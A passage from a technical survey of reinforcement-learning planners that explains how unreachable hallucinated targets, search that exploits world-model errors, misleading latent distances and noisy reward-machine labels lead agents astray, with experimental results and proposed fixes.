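where $r$ is the discounted reward the agent collects on the way and $V(s_k)$ is the value of carrying on from the state where it stops.

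A planner has to compare targets before the agent moves, when it doesn't yet know $s_k$, so it uses $V(g)$ in place of $V(s_k)$. This is correct if the agent reaches $g$. If $g$ is unreachable, $D$ is infinite, and the agent is somewhere else when the time runs out. $V(g)$ is then irrelevant to the reward the agent will earn. The discount is also wrong, because the planner calculates it from an estimated distance to a state the agent will never reach.

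Both numbers can still look good, because a neural network returns an output for any input, even one unlike its training data. Suppose a treasure worth 1 is 20 steps away and $\gamma = 0.95$. The real route is worth $0.95^{19}$, about 0.38. The generator proposes an unreachable target, which the estimators wrongly place 3 steps from the agent and 2 steps from the treasure. The route through this target seems to take 5 steps and be worth $0.95^{4}$, about 0.81. The planner therefore picks it, although the agent can never reach the target.

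The false target acts as a shortcut in the graph. *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from Skipper's test world, in which unreachable targets seemed close to every other state and so appeared to offer a quick route to a distant goal. A single bad target spoils a plan if it scores highest, and a planner's search tends to favor such errors (see the next section).

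### Reachable, impossible and blocked targets

The test world is a grid called SwordShieldMonster. The agent moves one cell at a time in four directions and must avoid lava, which ends the episode. A sword and a shield lie in random cells, and a monster guards a treasure. The agent earns a reward only if it reaches the monster with both items, and the episode ends if it arrives missing either one. A difficulty setting controls the amount of lava, but a safe path always exists.

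The agent picks up an item by walking onto its cell and can never put it down. The states fall into four groups: neither item, sword only, shield only, and both. An agent with neither item can reach all four groups. With only the sword, it can reach only "sword only" and "both", and with both items it can only stay in "both".

Zhao and colleagues sort targets into three categories, here called reachable, impossible and blocked. A target is reachable if some policy leads to it from the present state. An impossible target matches no state the agent could ever reach. Examples are a grid with no agent in it and a grid with the agent in a cell surrounded by lava. A blocked target is a real state of the task, but the agent cannot reach it from its present state. Once the agent has taken the sword, for example, any state in which it doesn't have the sword is blocked.

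Blocked targets are easy to overlook because nothing is wrong with the picture. The same target was reachable a few steps earlier and would still be reachable for another agent. Whether a target is blocked depends on both the current state and the target, so a filter that inspects only the generator's output cannot detect blocked targets. Many tasks have none. In an ordinary maze, for example, the agent can always walk back.

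The agent may chase either kind of unreachable target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao's thesis, describes the resulting actions as often erratic, which an observer would take for a capability failure. But if the target shows the agent in a particular cell without the sword, an agent that already has the sword can walk to that cell, where its arrival doesn't count as success, and may linger there. This would look like competent pursuit of a pointless goal. If the target lies beyond a safety limit, such as a patch of lava, the attempt itself may be the main harm.

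An estimator can also make the reverse error and treat a reachable target as unreachable. This removes a good option, and the planner may then choose an impossible or blocked one.

### Training on targets the agent has already reached

Skipper's estimators learn by hindsight relabelling, a standard way to train agents that pursue changing goals. An untrained agent usually misses its target, so its experience contains few successes to learn from. Hindsight relabelling takes a state the agent visited and treats it as if it had been the target. For example, a failed trip to the shield becomes a successful trip to wherever the agent ended up.

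The most common version, called "future", picks the new target from later in the same episode. The agent reached every one of these targets, so an estimator trained on them can learn how far away a target is but has no examples of unreachable targets to learn from.

Another version, "episode", picks the target from any moment in the same episode, including earlier ones. Some of these targets are blocked, because the agent cannot return to a state from before it took the sword. But an agent that takes the sword first never passes through a "shield only" state in that episode, so the data never pair a "sword only" state with a "shield only" target, however many episodes the agent completes.

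Neither version includes an impossible target, since the agent cannot have visited one. During planning, however, the generator may propose impossible and blocked targets, and the estimators' outputs for them are guesses. More practice of the same kind doesn't correct those guesses. The coin corridor had a similar gap because training never included a coin on the left, but the designers could have moved the coin. More varied experience still wouldn't include states that cannot occur.

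Short episodes add to the problem. Lava is common in SwordShieldMonster, and training episodes may start almost anywhere and last at most 128 steps. Most pairs of states from a single episode are therefore close together, so the estimators are trained on few distant targets that the agent could reach.

### An evaluator that learns to reject targets

Zhao and colleagues leave the generator alone, since they doubt that any training could stop it from making mistakes. They add a separate network, the evaluator, which learns how many steps the agent would need to get from a given state to a given target. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate:

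$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g).$$

The estimate $D(s',g)$ is set to 0 if $s'$ matches the target, and to infinity if the episode ended in $s'$ without a match.

When a target is reachable, the distance at the target is fixed at zero, and the other estimates build on it. The state before the target gets a distance of 1, the state before that gets 2, and so on. An unreachable target provides no fixed zero. If the evaluator initially estimates that the target is 3 steps from every state, the next round of updates raises the estimate to 1 + 3 = 4, the following round raises it to 5, and it keeps rising. The method needs only a test of whether a state matches a target, so nobody has to label targets as good or bad.

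The evaluator outputs a 16-bin histogram of the number of steps needed to reach the target. Adding up the first $\tau$ bins gives the probability of reaching the target within $\tau$ steps, so the same network can serve planners that look one step ahead or many. Replacing each number of steps $t$ with $\gamma^t$ turns the histogram into the discounts that Skipper's graph uses. The last bin covers 16 steps or more, so the evaluator gives much the same output for a reachable target 20 steps away as for an impossible one. Skipper can work around this by chaining nearer checkpoints.

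The update rule helps only if unreachable targets appear in the training data. Two further kinds of relabelling supply them. "Generate" pairs a target produced by the generator with a real state from the agent's memory. The original Skipper included an early form of this. "Pertask" picks a target from any past episode in the same task, so it can pair a "sword only" state from one episode with a "shield only" target from another.

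| Relabelling | Where the training target comes from | Impossible targets | Blocked targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Later in the same episode | None | None |
| Episode | Any moment in the same episode | None | Some |
| Generate | The generator's own proposals | Those the generator proposes | Those the generator proposes |
| Pertask | Any episode in the same task | None | All that the agent has visited |

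The evaluator can learn that no real state leads to an impossible target, but not how far that target is from other states, because no real step starts at the target. In the treasure example, the evaluator would keep its false estimate that the target is 2 steps from the treasure. This doesn't matter much for planning, because every route starts at the agent's real position, so cutting the connections from real states to impossible targets removes those targets from every route.

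### Why the training data need a mixture

The two new kinds of relabelling work badly alone. In the 2024 experiments, Zhao and colleagues used no separate evaluator and changed only the training data for Skipper's own estimators. Estimators trained only on "generate" recognised impossible targets well but judged distances to reachable ones poorly, and the agent did badly in new tasks. Training only on "pertask" gave the worst test results, because the estimators trained mostly on distant pairs and misjudged short trips, which matter most for the next move. Mixtures with "episode" as the main component did significantly better.

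The evaluator's standard mixture is 50% "episode", 25% "pertask" and 25% "generate". Using it doesn't require knowing whether the task has blocked targets. A designer who knows that a task has none can drop "pertask" and increase the share of "generate".

The generator and the evaluator need different data. The evaluator has to train on unreachable targets to recognise them, but a generator trained on such targets learns to propose them more often. Skipper's generator produced blocked targets significantly more often with "episode" or "pertask" data than with "future" data. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the generator on "future" data and the estimators on a mixture. Many existing agents use one stream of data for both.

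### Experiments with three kinds of planner

The thesis gives the fullest account of the eight sets of experiments. Every comparison uses 20 runs with different random seeds. For each run on SwordShieldMonster with Skipper, the researchers created 50 training tasks on 12 by 12 grids with a difficulty of 0.4, and the agent trained on them for 1.5 million steps. They tested it on new grids, 20 at each of four difficulties (0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55), so the average difficulty was the same as in training. In the test tasks, the agent always started as far as possible from the monster, with neither item, which was a less favourable start than in training.

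The second test world, RandDistShift, has the same lava but no items to collect. The agent only has to reach a goal, so every unreachable target is impossible rather than blocked.

On SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the targets from Skipper's generator were impossible and about 5% were blocked. Because Skipper considers many targets at once, the chance that at least one is unreachable is much higher, about 63% for a graph with 12 checkpoints if the errors are independent. The rate for impossible targets never fell to zero, whichever relabelling the generator trained on.

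*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* plots the rates of delusional plans and the test results as curves with 95% confidence intervals. The table summarises their direction.

| Planner | World | Effect of adding the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | SwordShieldMonster, 12 × 12 | Significantly fewer plans with impossible or blocked targets, and better results in new tasks |
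| Skipper | RandDistShift | Fewer impossible targets chosen, and a further gain over an agent that already did well |
| LEAP | SwordShieldMonster, 8 × 8 | Fewer unreachable subgoals in plans, and better results in new tasks |
| LEAP | RandDistShift | A larger gain in new tasks than on SwordShieldMonster |
| Dyna | Both | More accurate values and better results on the training tasks |
| None (random movement) | Both, with targets of up to five states | Smaller errors for every category of target |

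LEAP is an older planner that looks for one chain of subgoals leading to the goal. It starts with a set of candidate chains, keeps those with the shortest estimated length, and produces new candidates from them. In these experiments, it used 512 candidates, 10 rounds and at most 3 subgoals per chain. One false subgoal that seems close to everything can make a chain look short, and LEAP has no alternative subgoals to fall back on. At Skipper's error rates, about 22% of random three-step chains would contain an unreachable subgoal, even before the search selects among them. On the 12 by 12 version of SwordShieldMonster, LEAP failed so often that the researchers could not analyse the results, so they switched to 8 by 8 grids.

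The mixture that worked best depended on the task. For Skipper on SwordShieldMonster, where blocked targets were the main problem, "episode" with "pertask" gave the best test results. On RandDistShift, "episode" with "generate" did best. LEAP also did best with "generate" on SwordShieldMonster, despite the blocked targets. The researchers attribute this to the extra data teaching LEAP to judge distances to reachable subgoals more accurately.

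That explanation makes the other results harder to interpret. The new training data improved estimates for reachable targets as well as unreachable ones, and Skipper's estimates visibly improved for distant reachable targets. Some of the gain in new tasks may therefore come from better distance estimates in general. Delusional plans did become rarer as test results improved, but the experiments don't measure how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad targets.

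### False states in background planning

Dyna instead learns a model that predicts the result of single steps, uses it to simulate extra steps in the background, and updates its value estimates as if those steps had really happened. If a simulated next state doesn't exist, its value is meaningless, and the update moves the value of a real state towards it. The error can outlast any single plan because it becomes part of the agent's value estimates.

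In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour et al. (2024) tested their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, which holds that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states misleads the agent. They compared four versions of Dyna. Three make such updates, and the fourth, which uses a model of what came before a state, does not. The results supported the hypothesis and suggested that the fourth version copes better with errors in the model.

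With the evaluator, Dyna can keep its usual direction of update. The evaluator estimates the probability that the agent could get from the real state to the simulated one in a single step, and Dyna skips the update if that probability is below 5%. Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) had already shown that rejecting such updates helps when an oracle provides perfect information about which states are real. The evaluator significantly improves Dyna without an oracle. The researchers measured this only on the 50 training tasks, because they did not expect Dyna to generalise as well as agents that plan when making each decision.

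### Limits of checking whether a target is reachable

All eight sets of experiments use small grid worlds in which the agent sees everything. This let the researchers compute the true distances and identify every unreachable target, which is rarely possible in a realistic environment. It also let the program test whether a state matches a target simply by comparing the two.

An agent that plans in a latent space has no such simple test. Zhao and colleagues also fitted the evaluator to DreamerV2, which learns from imagined sequences of latent states. They treated two latent states as matching if their representations were close and the agent predicted similar values, rewards and discounts for both. The gain was negligible in preliminary runs of 100,000 steps on Atari games. The researchers suspect that the latent states take much of the training to stabilize and that longer runs would show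 a difference, but they lacked the computing power to check.

A learned test of this kind also depends on the encoder. If the encoder merges the depot and the loading bay, the evaluator would count arrival at either as success. It would then learn to estimate a short distance to the depot with high confidence, even though the robot has never reached it.

The method applies to targets that are states or sets of states. Zhao and colleagues prove that a set's unreachable members do not affect whether it is feasible, so the evaluator should reject a set only if every member is unreachable. A planner can still overvalue a feasible set if it bases the set's value on the most attractive member and that member is unreachable. Some planners set other types of target, such as maximising a signal, which the researchers leave to future work.

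A perfect evaluator would still check only whether the agent can reach a target. Cell 5 of the coin corridor is easy to reach, so the evaluator would accept it even when the coin is in cell 1.

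## Planners that exploit errors in a learned abstract model

Some agents take their subgoals from the planner's best plan rather than from a subgoal generator. The subgoals are states that the world model predicts along that plan. If the plan looks good only because of an error in the model, its subgoals are likely to be wrong too.

### Searching over macro-actions

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level agent of this kind. The training program picks a few moments as waypoints from each recording of a robot or simulated agent. One network compresses all the actions between one waypoint and the next into a macro-action, a short list of numbers (four for the robot arm). A second network, the high-level world model, learns to predict the latent state at the next waypoint from the current latent state and the macro-action.

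The agent then plans as *H-JEPA* does. The top level searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is close to the goal image, and the first state predicted along that sequence becomes the lower level's subgoal.

Both levels need a way to search, and a common choice is the cross-entropy method. With typical settings it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 candidate action sequences at random from a bell curve.
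2. Use the world model to predict where each one ends, and measure the distance from there to the goal. This is the predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 candidates with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Fit a new bell curve to those 30 and draw the next 300 from it.

After 30 rounds, the centre of the last bell curve is the plan.

### Why a longer search can find a worse plan

The predicted cost of a plan $p$ is its true cost plus the model's error:

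$$\hat{c}(p) = c(p) + e(p).$$

A candidate can score well because $c(p)$ is low or because $e(p)$ is very negative, and the search does not distinguish between the two. Suppose that 300 candidates would all end 1 unit from the goal, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring candidate will then have a predicted distance of about 0.71 on average. With 9,000 candidates this falls to about 0.62, although every plan would still end 1 unit from the goal. The cross-entropy method can increase the problem because it samples each new round of candidates near the best ones from the last round. If the model underestimates the distance for a whole group of similar plans, the search may move into that group.

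Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out the current plan after every round of the search. In Wall, a task where an agent has to go through a door between two rooms, the share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

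Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated how far an action would change the position. As a result, the search favoured actions that were too large. When they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose to 82%.

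In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and search method, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that the search had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Those six include all three tests on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position.

The bad plans are hard to recognise from the model's predictions. On Wall, all but one of them had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real picture would be. These predicted ends differ from the hallucinated targets that Zhao and colleagues' evaluator learns to reject. They may be real, reachable places, but the planned actions don't lead there.

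Tian and colleagues therefore check the actions instead. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the action that would connect them, and the search penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimate. Their models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions connect the same two states, so the network estimates only the sum of the five. On Wall, this check raised success from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. It did not significantly improve the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and one of them dropped from 67% to 52% on Push-T.

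Planning again after a few actions also limits the damage. On Wall, an agent that stopped each search after ten rounds and planned a second time solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the problem arises whenever a search, by any method, concentrates on model errors that are rare in the training data.

### The case for planning at two levels

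A second level adds another model for a search to exploit, but it can also let a planner solve tasks that a single-level planner cannot. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on about 130 hours of robot video and then gave a real robot arm one picture of the desired result. With two levels, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of trials, and did the same with a box in 60%. The single-level planner never succeeded with either object.

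The single-level planner failed because its search prefers states that resemble the goal picture, and the arm has to move away from the pictured result to fetch the cup first. When the researchers supplied an extra picture of the moment of grasping, the same planner succeeded 80% of the time with either object. Its world model was evidently good enough, but the planner had lacked an intermediate target.

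The high-level model also predicts better over long periods. To predict two seconds ahead, it makes one prediction, while the low-level model makes up to 16 in a row and their errors accumulate. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

At the longest goal distance Zhang and colleagues tested on Push-T, 75 steps, a two-level hierarchy raised success from 17% to 61%. A single-level model with slightly more parameters than the whole hierarchy reached 15%, so the gain was not due to size alone.

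Zhang and colleagues' system keeps every level in the same latent space, whereas *H-JEPA* gives each level its own. In a maze with a simulated ant robot, using three levels raised *H-JEPA*'s success rate from 18% to 73% with less computation. This was nearly twice the rate that Zhang and colleagues' design achieved with the same data, training settings and number of levels. The two designs did about equally well on Push-T and in a four-room navigation task. With three levels, both did badly on Push-T, probably because its recordings are short. Training a three-level model requires long clips, so it had 58% as many examples as the single-level model.

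### A hierarchy that made planning worse

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to get the same benefit with little compute. They started with LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small single-level world model that plans from images, and kept its 18 million parameters fixed. On top of it they trained a high-level model and a macro-action encoder with a combined 12.5 million parameters. They tested the result on Push-T with goals 25, 50 and 75 steps away. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with the best settings found for each planner, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

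| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Two levels, free search | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Two levels, search near training macro-actions | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| The same, with staged execution | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

When the top level used an ordinary cross-entropy search, adding the second level made the planner worse at every distance. At 50 steps, where the second level should have helped, the success rate fell by 14 points.

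To find out which part was at fault, Caselli and colleagues replaced the high level's subgoals with real intermediate states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%. The frozen low level could evidently follow good subgoals, so the high level's own subgoals were mostly at fault.

They then checked the high-level model's predictions for plans with two macro-actions against the recording. The table shows the error in each predicted state.

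| Macro-actions | Error in the first state | Error in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The macro-actions from the recording led to the second state, but the model predicted that they would miss it by 0.216. The search found other macro-actions with a predicted miss about 20 times smaller. It scored only the second state, so nothing kept the first state realistic, even though the agent uses that state as its subgoal. For example, a warehouse robot with this fault might plan a route that ends at the depot but has its first subgoal inside a wall.

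The planner seems to have chosen bad subgoals. When the researchers decoded them into images, the results were blurred and didn't match positions the agent could reach, while images decoded from predictions for real macro-actions were clear. A large first-stage error alone wouldn't prove that the subgoals were bad, because there may be another good route to the goal.

The two-state comparison also doesn't explain the whole drop. The 38.7% came from a planner that freely chose one macro-action at a time, so the state it scored was the subgoal itself, and it still did worse than planning with no upper level. With two macro-actions, the free search solved 35.3%.

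Macro-actions are probably easier to exploit than ordinary actions. Motor commands have a limited range, and the robot can execute any sequence of permitted commands. A macro-action is a point in a learned space, here with 32 dimensions, and many points in that space may not correspond to any sequence of commands. The high-level model still returns a prediction for them. Tian and colleagues searched over ordinary actions on Push-T and found low failure rates, which fits this explanation.

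### Keeping the search near familiar macro-actions

Caselli and colleagues addressed this problem by restricting the search. They encoded macro-action sequences from the training recordings and stored them in a bank. Each candidate plan is a random entry from the bank plus a small change, and the cross-entropy method adjusts only the changes. This raised success at 50 steps from 38.7% to 48.7%, still slightly below the single-level planner. At 75 steps, success rose from 15.3% to 32.7%.

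Staged execution further raised success at the middle distance, 50 steps, to 64.0%. The high level plans once at the start, stores its list of subgoals, and gives each one to the low level for a fixed time. The low level keeps replanning towards the current subgoal.

The two changes worked much better together than apart. For plans with two macro-actions, with other settings equal, the free search solved 35.3%. Restricting the search alone gave 34.7%, staged execution alone 42.0%, and both together 64.0%. Caselli and colleagues suspected that constant replanning disrupts a good sequence of subgoals. Staged execution may also help because the agent eventually aims at the second predicted state, which is the one the search scored. At 75 steps, staged execution did worse than replanning because the agent cannot correct a poor list of subgoals once it has started.

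The comparison with the single-level planner somewhat favors the hierarchy. At 50 steps, the researchers tried three settings for the single level and eight for each type of two-level search, and the best of eight noisy results tends to be higher than the best of three. The hierarchy's low-level search also considered three times as many candidates per round.

Restricting the search can rule out good plans that are unlike anything in the recordings. In Tian and colleagues' tests, limiting each action to the range seen in training raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it from 77% to 70% in another two-room task, TwoRoom. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the limit didn't reduce the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose. Each action there was ordinary on its own, but the model was wrong about the combination. A bank of whole sequences preserves combinations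 of actions better than separate limits on each number do, and Caselli and colleagues' best staged results came from sampling whole sequences.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhang et al. and Caselli et al. both tested goals 50 and 75 steps away on Push-T, and their single-level planners had similar success rates. In Zhang et al., adding a level raised success from 55% to 78% at 50 steps and from 17% to 61% at 75 steps. In Caselli et al., it lowered success from 52.7% to 38.7% at 50 steps and from 18.0% to 15.3% at 75 steps. Three differences between the studies might explain these opposite results.

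One difference is model size. Zhang and colleagues' high-level model for Push-T has 75 million parameters, about six times as many as Caselli and colleagues trained. Caselli and colleagues warn that their findings may apply only to compact models. But *H-JEPA* builds on the same small LeWM design, and even its version with a single shared latent space beat the single-level planner on average in all four simulated environments tested.

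Another possible factor is freezing the lower level. This seems less important, because Zhang and colleagues also added their upper level to existing low-level models and, in a maze task, kept the pretrained low-level model frozen. Caselli and colleagues tried training everything together and found no measurable gain.

The remaining difference is whether the search had limits from the start. Caselli and colleagues' first version had none. Zhang and colleagues' agent stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training and starts its search from their average and spread. In every round, it clips each number in a candidate macro-action to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values. *H-JEPA* does nearly the same with 4,000 stored macro-actions, although it searches by gradient descent, adjusting each candidate step by step to lower the predicted cost.

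Limits on the search therefore look like the most important difference, but no one has run the decisive experiment of removing them from Zhang and colleagues' system. Caselli and colleagues found that adding limits helps their agent a good deal but still leaves it well short of 78% and 61%, so model size or some other difference probably matters too.

The size of the macro-action matters even when the search is limited. Zhang and colleagues' robot arm often had no valid plan when the macro-action had fewer than four numbers. With many more, the plans were valid but the subgoals were harder for the low level to reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest using feedback from the low level when choosing subgoals, which would make the search take the first predicted state into account.

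### Distance in latent space as a proxy goal

These planners can fail even when the model's predictions are correct, because the search minimises a distance between lists of numbers, and that distance can be a poor guide to the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with LeWM in TwoRoom, where a dot has to go through a doorway and each picture depends only on the dot's position. The planner solved 91% of problems with goals 25 steps away and 27% of those with goals 75 steps away.

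They placed the dot at 1,882 positions and measured the latent distance from each to the goal. Within 12 pixels of the goal, latent distance ranked positions almost correctly by the length of their shortest path to the goal (rank correlation 0.91). Over the whole area, the correlation was −0.17. Some places far from the goal, including a strip along a corner of the starting room, had a much lower latent distance than their surroundings. Every time the agent failed, it had become stuck in one of these places.

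You and colleagues then replaced the learned predictions with exact ones from the simulator. If prediction errors had caused the failures, the success rate should have risen. Instead, with goals 75 steps away, it fell from 24% to 19%, so the agent was failing because it followed its objective.

Changing the measure of distance worked much better. You et al. encoded 5,000 training pictures, connected each to its near neighbours, and measured distance as the shortest path through these connections, much like measuring a journey along roads instead of straight through a mountain. Without changing the world model, this raised success on goals 75 steps away from 27% to 94.6% with learned predictions, and to 100% with exact ones. By contrast, giving the original planner four times as many candidates added at most 3.2 points on any of four tasks.

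So latent distance is an unusual proxy goal in this case, because the goal always has a distance of zero and an agent that could compare every state would choose it. But the planner searches only 25 steps ahead. If the goal is farther away, the planner has to choose among the states within reach, and it may choose a corner over the doorway. An observer who saw it go to the corner and stay there might well conclude that the corner was its goal. The encoder that merges the depot with the loading bay has a worse fault, because the wrong place also has a distance of zero and a longer search would not help.

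This also helps explain why a hierarchy can work, since subgoals are close by, where latent distance is more reliable. In recordings of expert behaviour, *H-JEPA*'s low-level distance to the next subgoal fell almost steadily (rank correlations between 0.89 and 1.00), while the distance to the final goal fell much less steadily (0.48 to 0.75). However, the top level still has to choose its plan by latent distance to the final goal.

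Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three ways of training a latent space. Planning succeeded 88% of the time with the one that best captured straight-line distance, and 98% with another that captured it less well. A planner needs to know how many steps away the goal is, and straight-line distance is a good guide to that only in open space. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) proposes training the latent space so that distance in it matches the cost of reaching the goal. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns a measure of progress from the order of events in recordings. Planning with this measure helped where the layout of the space determines the route, but ordinary distance worked better in tasks that involve touching and moving objects. The method of You and colleagues also left many of those tasks unsolved.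 With exact predictions, it solved 36% of Push-T problems with goals 100 steps away.

A more abstract latent space can bring the proxy closer to the intended goal. A goal picture of the ant in the maze shows its legs in a particular position, but the task requires only that it reach the right place. In *H-JEPA*, the upper levels keep the ant's location and lose much of the detail about its legs. In one test, the researchers planned with the lowest-level model alone and changed only the space in which they measured the distance to the goal. Using the second level's space gave a success rate of 31%, compared with 18% for the separately trained single-level planner. The same change brought no clear benefit on Push-T or in the cube task, where the upper levels hadn't discarded any particular kind of detail.

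The upper levels tend to discard details that are hard to predict, even when the goal depends on them. *H-JEPA* also trained its encoder on videos of real robot arms in which the room, lighting and objects changed from one recording to the next. With the original training method, the encoder kept the identity of the scene, which is easy to predict, and lost the moving arm. It therefore encoded a goal picture with the arm over the shelf in nearly the same way as one with the arm over the table. The resulting plans scored zero on a measure of how closely they followed an expert's movements, no better than leaving the arm still. *H-JEPA* fixed this by also training a network to infer the robot's action from two consecutive latent states, which forced the encoder to keep information about the arm.

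## Goals written in symbols that a learned model must interpret

A goal picture includes details that the task doesn't need, such as the position of the ant's legs. Designers can leave those details out by writing the goal in symbols. A goal like "package at depot" is short, and anyone can check that it is what the designers want. But the agent still has to decide from its camera images whether the package is at the depot, often using a learned model. If the model is wrong, the agent can work towards something else even though the written goal is correct.

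### Reward machines and the labels they depend on

In many tasks, the right reward depends on what has already happened. A mining robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot should earn a reward on arrival only if it dug up gold earlier. A reward based only on the robot's position would be the same either way. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through a task. It has a few states, and each transition between them has a condition and a reward. The conditions combine propositions, statements that are true or false at each step.

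The mining task needs two propositions, "digs gold" and "at depot". The machine starts in the state "no gold yet" and moves to "has gold" when "digs gold" becomes true. The task then ends with a reward of 1 when "at depot" is true.

A labelling function $L$ connects the machine to the environment by listing the propositions that are true at each step. If $u_t$ is the machine's state at time $t$ and $\delta$ stands for its arrows, then

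$$u_{t+1} = \delta\bigl(u_t,\; L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

The reward depends only on the current step and the pair $(s_t, u_t)$, so an agent that knows $s_t$ and $u_t$ can use standard learning algorithms. Adding $u_t$ to the state also makes it possible to express goals that depend on more than the agent's position, like the goal in the coin corridor.

Most of this research assumes that the labels are always right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when they can be wrong, in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. An earlier version, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a self-driving car that is penalised for running red lights. Slush on the lens, glare or a truck ahead can hide the light, and whether the car follows the rule "don't cross on red" then depends on how well it guesses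 the colour.

### Digging for gold in the wrong place

In the paper's running example, a mining robot moves around a small grid. Four cells along the right edge contain gold, and two cells nearer the robot's side contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot knows its position but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. It has a fixed estimate of the probability that each of these six cells contains gold, and for one of the pyrite cells that estimate is 0.6.

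Li and colleagues compare three ways of using such estimates to track the machine's state.

The Naive method rounds every estimate to true or false and runs the machine on the result. When the robot digs in the cell estimated at 0.6, the method records that the robot has gold. It discards the uncertainty, and any mistake carries over into every later state it computes.

Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state of the machine. At each step it combines the old probabilities with the new label probabilities:

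$$\tilde{u}_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma} \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u')\,\Pr(\sigma)\;\mathbf{1}\bigl[\delta(u',\sigma)=u\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over the possible sets of true propositions and the last factor is 1 if $\sigma$ moves the machine from $u'$ to $u$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot digs in a cell whose estimate is 0.3. Its belief that it has gold becomes 0.3. If it digs there again, the belief rises to 0.51, and after $k$ digs it is $1-0.7^k$, which exceeds 0.97 by the tenth. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. In this grid the cell in fact contains pyrite, since the 0.6 cell is the only one that rounding gets wrong.

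The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings are related. In the mining task, Li and colleagues had it update its belief only on the first dig in each cell.

They trained a robot with each method for a million steps. The Naive robot typically dug in the nearby pyrite cell and went straight to the depot. The robot with independent updating dug in the same cells repeatedly before going to the depot. The robot with temporal modelling dug in several different cells, which is the sensible strategy when any one cell may be worthless.

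### Why the true reward did not correct the agents

All these robots trained on the true reward, because Li and colleagues assume that the correct labels determine the reward during training and that only the finished agent has to do without them. The faulty labels affected only the robot's information about its own progress. A delivery of pyrite therefore earned the Naive robot nothing in training, but the robot still made such deliveries afterward.

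Li and colleagues prove that the choice of labelling model does not affect the best possible behaviour. The model computes its labels from the agent's own history, so a policy that uses the whole history can ignore or correct the labels. The failures must therefore come from how real agents learn.

In the mining task, the robot estimated an action's value by averaging over the machine's states, weighted by its belief in each. As its belief in "has gold" approached 1, its estimate for going to the depot approached that of a robot that really had gold. Another dig therefore seemed worthwhile, and it reduced the robot's reward very little, because each move carried a penalty of 0.02 and digging carried none.

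Li and colleagues also trained agents without the labels. These agents received no estimate of the machine's state, had to learn from memory alone, and made little progress on any task.

### A red light and a dirty kitchen

Two other tasks use image observations and neural networks. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home through the same junction. It has only a forward-facing camera, but it can drive in reverse. If it crosses on red, it receives a penalty when it gets home.

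An agent that reverses into the junction can't see the light. Because the light is red less than half the time, the Naive method then always rounds "crossed on red" to false. With this method, the agent learned to reverse through the junction, even on red, to get past it faster. The penalty arrives long after the crossing, and the agent's record contains no offence to explain it, which probably makes the error harder to correct. With either of the other methods, the agent faced the light and waited for green.

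In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving the house once the dishes are clean, the stove is wiped and the bin is empty. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of already being done, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen.

Independent updating treats every step in the foyer as a new 1/3 chance that the dishes are clean. After $t$ steps, its probability that they have been clean at some point is $1-(2/3)^t$. The true chance that all three chores are done at the start is 1/27, or about 4%, but after ten steps in the foyer the method puts the probability that all three have been done at about 95%. The robot wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores. It would have been penalized 0.05 for opening the door and 0.05 for each chore, and according to its beliefs there was nothing left to do.

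The Naive method rounded 1/3 down to 0 and so assumed that no chore was done. This assumption was often false, but the method succeeded here because the assumption sent the robot into the kitchen, where it could see which chores were done.

| Method | Gold mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
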